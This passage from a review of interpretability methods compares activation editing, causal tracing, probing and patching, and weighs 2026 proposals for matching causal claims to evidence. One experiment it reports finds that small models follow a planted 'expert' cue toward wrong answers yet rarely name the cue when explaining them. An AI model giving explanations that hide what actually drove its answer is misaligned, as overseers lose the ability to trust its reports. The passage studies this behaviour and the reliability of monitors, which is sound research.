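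Editing the same activations gave little control over the move. Adding a vector associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing a small subspace with its value from another decision never produced the intended action, and replacing the whole state at all 12 tokens did so in at most 20.8 per cent of cases. Editing the written reasoning was far more effective. When the model gave its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, adding one sentence in favour of the runner-up always changed its preferred move.

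However, the probe measured how decided the model was, while the edits were meant to change which move it chose. Activity at a site could accurately reflect the model's confidence without controlling whether it chose left or right. Okcu and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the model ignores the information they decoded.

### Different questions

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows which activations carry enough information to restore an answer, while editing shows which weights an experimenter can change to produce a new answer. Because the experimenter supplies the new answer, the edited layer need not have held the old one.

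One suggested explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up across others. Suppose layers 5 and 6 each add 2 to the score of "Seattle" relative to "Paris", and layer 12 adds nothing. An edit that makes layer 12 subtract 10 will change the answer to "Paris", even though tracing would correctly point to layers 5 and 6.

This explains well why ROME succeeds almost uniformly across layers, which no one could have predicted even from a perfect map of where facts are stored. It also fits the truthfulness study, in which probes measured what could be read from a head and the trained edits measured what the head could be made to write. But it doesn't explain how the information needed to affect one subject and not others is available to an edit in an uninvolved layer.

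### Edits that create a new route

Makelov and colleagues supply a mechanism by connecting ROME to patching along a single direction. Let u_A and u_B be an MLP's neuron activations at the subject's last token in the base and source runs, and let d be a unit vector. Patching along d changes the MLP's output by

a = (d·(u_B − u_A)) Wd.

Now leave the activation alone and add abᵀ to the matrix, choosing any b for which b·u_A = 1. On the base prompt, the edited matrix gives

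(W + abᵀ)u_A = Wu_A + a(b·u_A) = Wu_A + a,

which is exactly the patched output. If b = C⁻¹u_A / (u_AᵀC⁻¹u_A), this is a ROME edit with u_A as the key and the patched output as the value. Any patch along one direction in an MLP therefore has a matching rank-one edit, even if the patch works by activating a dormant direction.

In the three-unit network, where the hidden values are (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), patching along the mixture of h1 and h2 from x = 5 into x = 3 raises the output by 2. The matching edit uses a = 2 and b = (⅓, 0, 0), which satisfies b·(3, 0, 3) = 1. It changes the output weights to (⅔, 2, 1), so the network now outputs 2 + 3 = 5 when x is 3. The edit makes the output depend on h1, which the network did not use before. Unlike the patch, the edit is permanent and affects other inputs, so an input of 6 now gives 10 instead of 6.

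Makelov and colleagues tested this with the directions they had learned in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers for changing facts. Copying the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect on the model's preference between the two answers, so the layer was not normally passing on the difference. Converted into weight edits, the patches changed the answers about as well as they had before. Wu and colleagues objected that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, but this matters less here because an edit to one fact only has to work for that fact.

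This shows that such edits exist, but not that ROME finds them. Going from a ROME edit back to a patch is harder, because a patch along a unit vector can make only a limited change. Makelov and colleagues therefore used a more flexible intervention that replaces an activation x with x − (v·x)v, where v can have any length. This is equivalent to a rank-one edit that adds −(Wv)vᵀ to the matrix W.

In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, some vectors v closely reproduced ROME's edits. Keeping only the part of v that can affect the MLP's output reduced every rewrite score to below 0.001. The reproduced edits, much like the new route through h1, therefore depended on reading information from directions the original MLP ignored.

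Those layers come after layer 18, where Meng and colleagues found that edits generalise best. The evidence for new routes is therefore strongest in the layers where successful editing most needs explaining, but it does not show whether edits near layer 18 overwrite a stored fact in place. The match between the two interventions is also approximate, and the researchers compared only the edited answers and the overall size of the change, not the effects on related facts.

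The same mechanism could explain the results for the random attention heads, since those edits also have rank one and can read from the whole layer, but this is still a conjecture. The truthfulness study measured how well probes could read each head but not whether the unedited model used it, so some of the five heads where editing succeeded may already have had a role that the probes missed.

### Weak interventions and poor localization

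Some gaps may exist because the intervention was too weak. In the truthfulness study, the researchers ranked the heads and calculated the fixed vectors from the same kind of activations, so a head with an inaccurate probe was likely to get a noisy vector. The trained edits later showed that the simple edit had failed on random heads because of those vectors.

The same doubt applies to the agent experiments. A better vector might control the move, and the model can still attend to the rest of its reasoning when an experimenter changes only the last 12 tokens. Replacing more of the written reasoning changes all the activations that depend on it, which may be why edits to the text worked so much better. But weak interventions cannot explain the results for factual edits, because those edits succeed almost everywhere.

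The localization may also be wrong, since Zhang and Nanda found much weaker tracing peaks when they replaced the subject instead of adding noise. Hase and colleagues got similar results with zero ablation and with wider restoration windows, so an error specific to one setting is less likely, but they did not try replacing the subject. A more accurate localization method might predict which edits generalise to paraphrases, but it could hardly improve predictions of the rewrite score, because so little variation was left to predict.

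Poor localization more naturally explains the results for the probe-selected heads, since an accurate probe is not evidence that the model uses a head to produce its output.

### Where location has helped

Tracing did help Meng and colleagues choose what kind of site to edit. It pointed to middle-layer MLPs and to the subject's last token, where edits generalised better and had fewer side effects than edits at other tokens. When the researchers edited late attention layers instead, the model tended to repeat the new answer without applying it to other wordings. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped in these ways, but they note that nobody had tested whether it predicts the best token for each individual fact.

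Location matters more when the edit is less flexible. Adding a fixed vector to 16 heads in Alpaca works much better with probe-selected heads than with random ones. The advantage disappears only with enough data and computing power to train the edit.

In the JSON experiment, a location led directly to a successful intervention. Galeone and colleagues decoded the model's developing prediction at each layer and found that the model settled on either plain output or formatting marks in layers 20 to 25. Adding the format direction in those layers removed the marks from every answer, while none of 100 random directions did. Copying the activations of those layers from a run without the marks also worked in all ten trials. These controls show that the direction matters. To show that the layers matter too, the researchers would have to make equally strong edits in other layers.

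## Which evidence each kind of claim needs

An edit can succeed at a site that never stored the fact, and a probe can decode information from a site that the model doesn't use. Researchers therefore need a test that matches the claim, with controls that would expose the most likely false positives.

| Claim | Test | Controls | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Train a stated kind of decoder and score it on new inputs | Random labels, the raw input, an untrained copy of the network | A monitor can read the variable here | Whether the model uses it |
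| Necessary | Remove the site's contribution and measure the behaviour | Several replacement values, random sites of the same size, other behaviours | The behaviour depends on the site under these replacements | What information the site carries |
| Sufficient given the rest | Copy the site's clean activation into a corrupted run | Other sites of the same size, source runs that share the answer but not the variable | The site can restore the behaviour with the rest of the network's help | Whether ordinary runs depend on the site |
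| Sufficient alone | Keep the site or circuit and ablate everything else | Random circuits of the same size, several replacement values | The circuit can produce the behaviour from whatever the ablation leaves intact | Whether other circuits can produce it too |
| Used | Swap the site's activation between ordinary inputs that differ in the variable | Source runs that keep the variable and change something else; for a learned direction, also whole-state patching and an algorithm known to be false | On these inputs, a different value would have changed the output through this site | Other routes and other kinds of input |
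| Editable | Make a stated kind of change at the site and measure the desired behaviour | The same kind of change at other sites, random changes of the same size, unrelated behaviours | This change controls the behaviour | Whether the site held the information beforehand |

For a learned direction, a claim of use also needs evidence about which components write the variable there and which read it.

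If a model uses a variable at a site, some decoder must be able to read the variable there, and at least one edit must work, namely the swap itself. But neither decodability nor a successful edit implies use, and h1 and h2 in the three-unit network are counterexamples. Use doesn't imply that the site is necessary, because backups may take over when the experimenter removes it.

### One sentence at six strengths

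Suppose someone claims that, in a model that processes text from left to right, "subject number is represented at the subject token in layer 2 and determines the verb". In "The key to the cabinets", the subject is "key" and the right verb is "is". The claim doesn't specify which part of layer 2, so the site here will be the residual stream at the subject token after that layer.

| Claim | Rewritten sentence | Result that would refute it |
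|---|---|---|
| Readable | A linear probe can tell from the site whether the subject is singular or plural, more accurately than from the word alone. | The probe does no better on the site than on the word's initial vector. |
| Necessary | The model stops preferring the right verb form when the site has its average activation over singular and plural subjects. | The preference survives. |
| Sufficient given the rest | After noise in the subject's initial vector has removed the preference, restoring the site brings it back. | The preference does not return. |
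| Sufficient alone | The site and a named set of later components still favour the right verb form when every other component has its average activation. | The preference disappears. |
| Used | If the subject had been "keys", the resulting change at this site would have moved the model from "is" towards "are". | Copying the site's activation from "keys" has no such effect, or copying it from "door" has the same effect. |
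| Editable | Adding some vector of limited length at the site makes the model write "are" after a singular subject. | No vector of that length does so. |

The claim that a noun's number is readable from its vector needs a comparison with the initial vector, which may already encode number because most English nouns show it in their form. A better test would use "this sheep" and "these sheep". The word "sheep" is the same in both, so a probe on it can succeed only if attention has carried the number over from "this" or "these".

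The "door" control matters because copying the whole activation also changes what the subject means. Even with this control, passing the test this early in the network would be unsurprising. Before the first layer, replacing the subject's vector is the same as replacing the word, and two layers later most of the information may still be at that position. To show that layer 2 has a special role, the researcher would have to compare it with neighbouring layers. In BERT, erasing number at the subject's position reduced accuracy at every layer up to the eighth.

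The editable version of the claim is hard to refute, because a failed search for a vector counts against it only if the search would probably have found one if one existed.

The original sentence also joins two claims with "and", though both could be true without supporting the conclusion a reader will draw. Mueller explains the problem with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

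Similarly, even if subject number changes the activation in layer 2, and some change to that activation changes the verb, number may not affect the verb through layer 2. The plane formed by h1 and h2 in the three-unit network is an example.

Mueller cites two conditions from Halpern that together make it safe to infer that A causes C when A causes B and B causes C. A must be able to produce every value of B, and B must lie on every path from A to C. The first condition fails when A is grammatical number and B is an activation, because grammatical number has two values and an activation has vastly more. The experimenter therefore has to test the particular change in the activation that a different grammatical number would have made.

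### Pearl's ladder

Several proposals from 2026 try to keep such claims in line with their evidence. Joshi and colleagues sort claims by Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals, and would put the readable version on the bottom rung. The ladder is good at stopping researchers from concluding that a model uses a variable because a probe predicts it accurately. It helps less in separating use from editability, because ablation, patching, steering and weight edits are all interventions. Joshi and colleagues therefore also require researchers to say which rival explanations their evidence cannot exclude.

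They put necessity on the top rung. They argue that a researcher needs a model of the system that specifies what stays fixed in order to say that a particular answer would have been different without a site. This seems too strict for a claim about activations, because an experimenter can run the same prompt again with only the site changed, and Mueller, a co-author of the paper, had earlier described neural networks as complete causal graphs. But the researcher must still say what stays fixed, since freezing the backup components can reverse the result. The requirement makes more sense for a variable such as honesty, because nobody knows in advance which part of an activation represents it.

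Ranking claims by their wording proved difficult. In the paper's pilot study, 53.5 per cent of claims could be read as stronger than their evidence, or 47 per cent without counting those whose only fault was a conventional phrase such as "the circuit". Seven language models given the same 186 claims gave estimates ranging from 34 to 66 per cent. The paper's coding rules rank "encodes" with counterfactual claims, but its closing checklist ranks the word with associations. "Represented" in our invented sentence has the same problem, so it is safer to name the test than to look for the right verb.

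### Disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a rule modelled on econometrics, where authors usually state the assumptions that let them draw a causal conclusion from their data. An interpretability paper would have to do five things:

- say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim,
- name the strategy that supports the claim,
- list the assumptions in a numbered section,
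- give, for each core assumption, a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it,
- explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

Interpreting activation patching results requires assuming, among other things, that the patch does not activate a dormant route and that the chosen metric captures the behaviour. A large patching effect is not evidence for either assumption.

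To show that the rule is needed, one coder examined ten papers chosen to cover four areas of the field. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions, and three more did so partly. The other two were critiques of methods.

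Some of Lin and Liu's coding is questionable. They record the study of the indirect-object circuit as containing no test that could have falsified its assumptions, but the study tested whether the circuit was complete, and the circuit failed.

In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers but read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They found no dedicated section in any of the papers, but this is very weak evidence that the papers lack one, because an abstract could hardly contain it. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

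The coders often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a score for them. When another coder repeated the work, agreement with the settled labels on the same two questions was only 0.08 and 0.25. The audits are reasonable evidence that ten prominent papers lacked explicit lists of assumptions, but they can't be used to estimate how common this is in the field.

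### A control for each variable

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks researchers to run a control designed for the particular variable. The control should use the same procedure as the real intervention but carry no information about the variable's value. Only the excess counts as evidence:

specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the control.

As a test case, Eftekharizadeh asked whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. He or she gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain the answer, they attributed it to the expert at most 6.4 per cent of the time. A model could still be using the cue without mentioning it,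 so Eftekharizadeh also examined the model's internal computation as it produced the explanation.

One experiment copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it. This changed the model's predictions for the explanation by almost the same amount whether the copied run named the original option or a different one (0.194 against 0.189). With better-aligned prompts, the difference between the two was −0.0017, and its confidence interval included zero. Reporting only the total effect would have suggested that the patch carried the cue.

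In another experiment, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that represent which option the expert named. In Llama-3.2-3B, they accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation at layer 2 that came from changing the cue. Erasing the relevant direction had only 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the cue, but this was reliably larger than the effect of random directions with the typical geometry of the model's activations. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the option labels and fitted new directions in the same way. These reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The result failed the standard, which required the upper confidence limit for this share to be below 50 per cent.

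The scrambled control may be too severe. Its directions still combine the differences the cue made to the activations, so erasing one may remove some real information about the cue. The choice of layer may also have made an effect harder to find. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was most readable, and acknowledges that this favours early layers close to the cue's own words, whether or not the explanation uses them.

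A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard when the intervention swapped the direction's value instead of erasing it. But the swap changed the activations roughly three times as much as the scrambled control did and twelve times as much as the random one. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain, so the effect may have come from the disagreement. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats passing as necessary but not sufficient evidence of use, and failing as meaning only that use is "not established".

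### Where the proposals disagree

Suppose a paper on subject number says that an equally large effect from a scrambled-label direction would count against its claim, but doesn't test one. The paper would meet Lin and Liu's requirement for that assumption, but it would not have established its claim by Eftekharizadeh's standard. Disclosure takes less work than testing and shows other researchers what to check, but it doesn't help a reader who needs to rely on the claim now.

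The proposals also group claims differently. One scheme divides localization into representational, causal and editable kinds, while Joshi and colleagues group weight edits with patching. Treating editability separately fits the evidence on factual knowledge better, since edits succeed in layers where tracing shows little effect. A claim that a region is especially editable then requires a comparison with other regions, using the same kind of update and the same budget. But the "causal" category still combines necessity, sufficiency and use, and tests of these three can give different results for the same site.

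Quirke ranks four tests from lowest to highest: decoding, removal, repair, and moving a component's state into a prompt that asks for a different computation. Eight heads or sets of heads passed the first three tests, and all eight failed the last. The last test is stricter than the definition of use in one respect, because a head's state might matter in its own prompt without being usable in another. Failing it is therefore stronger evidence that a component doesn't hold a reusable variable than that it has no role at all.

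### Objections to having several standards

Many people who use these methods need only detection or control. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this objection from Neel Nanda and others, who argue that researchers should choose measurable tasks related to their final goal and judge methods by the results. For a monitor, the evidence in the table's readable row is enough. In the pilot study, the average rate of mismatch between wording and evidence was 35 per cent for applied papers and 64 per cent for papers on circuits, perhaps because the applied papers described how well a tool worked instead of what the model was doing.

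Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed there but fail on the real goal. They point to probes that have failed when the data changed. These probes were built on sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. When new data are available, a practical user can reasonably answer that testing on them would have revealed the failure without any theory of how the model works. This answer is weaker for rare or adversarial inputs, which are often the reason for having a monitor.

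Mueller similarly argues that knowing which components directly affect the output may be enough for editing or pruning a model, but predicting how the model will generalize requires knowing some of the components that feed them. An earlier study of Pythia-70M had found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but the resulting circuit did not show how the model computes that feature. Mueller traced it back through detectors for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. An engineer could remove the feature without knowing any of this, but the tracing shows that it responds mainly to numbers, which helps predict whether it also handles letters or weekdays.

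A deeper objection is that there may be no single answer to which component a redundant network normally uses. If two heads each carry the subject's number and either is enough, the verb may change only when the experimenter swaps both. The researcher can then say that the model uses the pair, and report separately what each head does with the other held fixed. If there is a main component and an idle backup, the researcher can name the active one. These claims are precise, but they don't guarantee a unique location, because several overlapping groups of components might meet the standard and none of the proposals gives a way to choose between them.

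Passing several tests can also give false confidence. The direction v in the three-unit network passed every test because they all relied on the same misleading mixture of units, so a further test on v would add little. Reusing data has a similar effect. When Eftekharizadeh erased the cue direction in Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was reliably above zero on the questions used to settle the design (0.0018) but not on the final test questions (−0.0006). Separate data protect against such chance findings but not against a direction that misleads in the same way on every input, so the tests also need to be vulnerable to different errors.

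A failed transfer test also needs to be interpreted cautiously. Quirke ran the test on a vector already known to carry a task. The vector raised the success rate from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but it never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. So a head that fails to override such an instruction may still carry the task.

Full testing takes a lot of work. Quirke ran the complete transfer test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and the number of groups of components to check for redundancy grows very quickly. But a researcher needs to test only the claim being made, so the easiest remedy is often to make a weaker claim. Trying whole-state patching before learning a direction can also save work, because patching involves no training.

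Lin and Liu answer the related complaints that their field is engineering and that formal standards are premature. They say the rule would exempt papers that make no causal claim and would only require other authors to state what their methods already assume. They concede that the required sections could become boilerplate, and propose guidance to help reviewers recognise empty statements. This will work only if reviewers have the time and knowledge to apply it.
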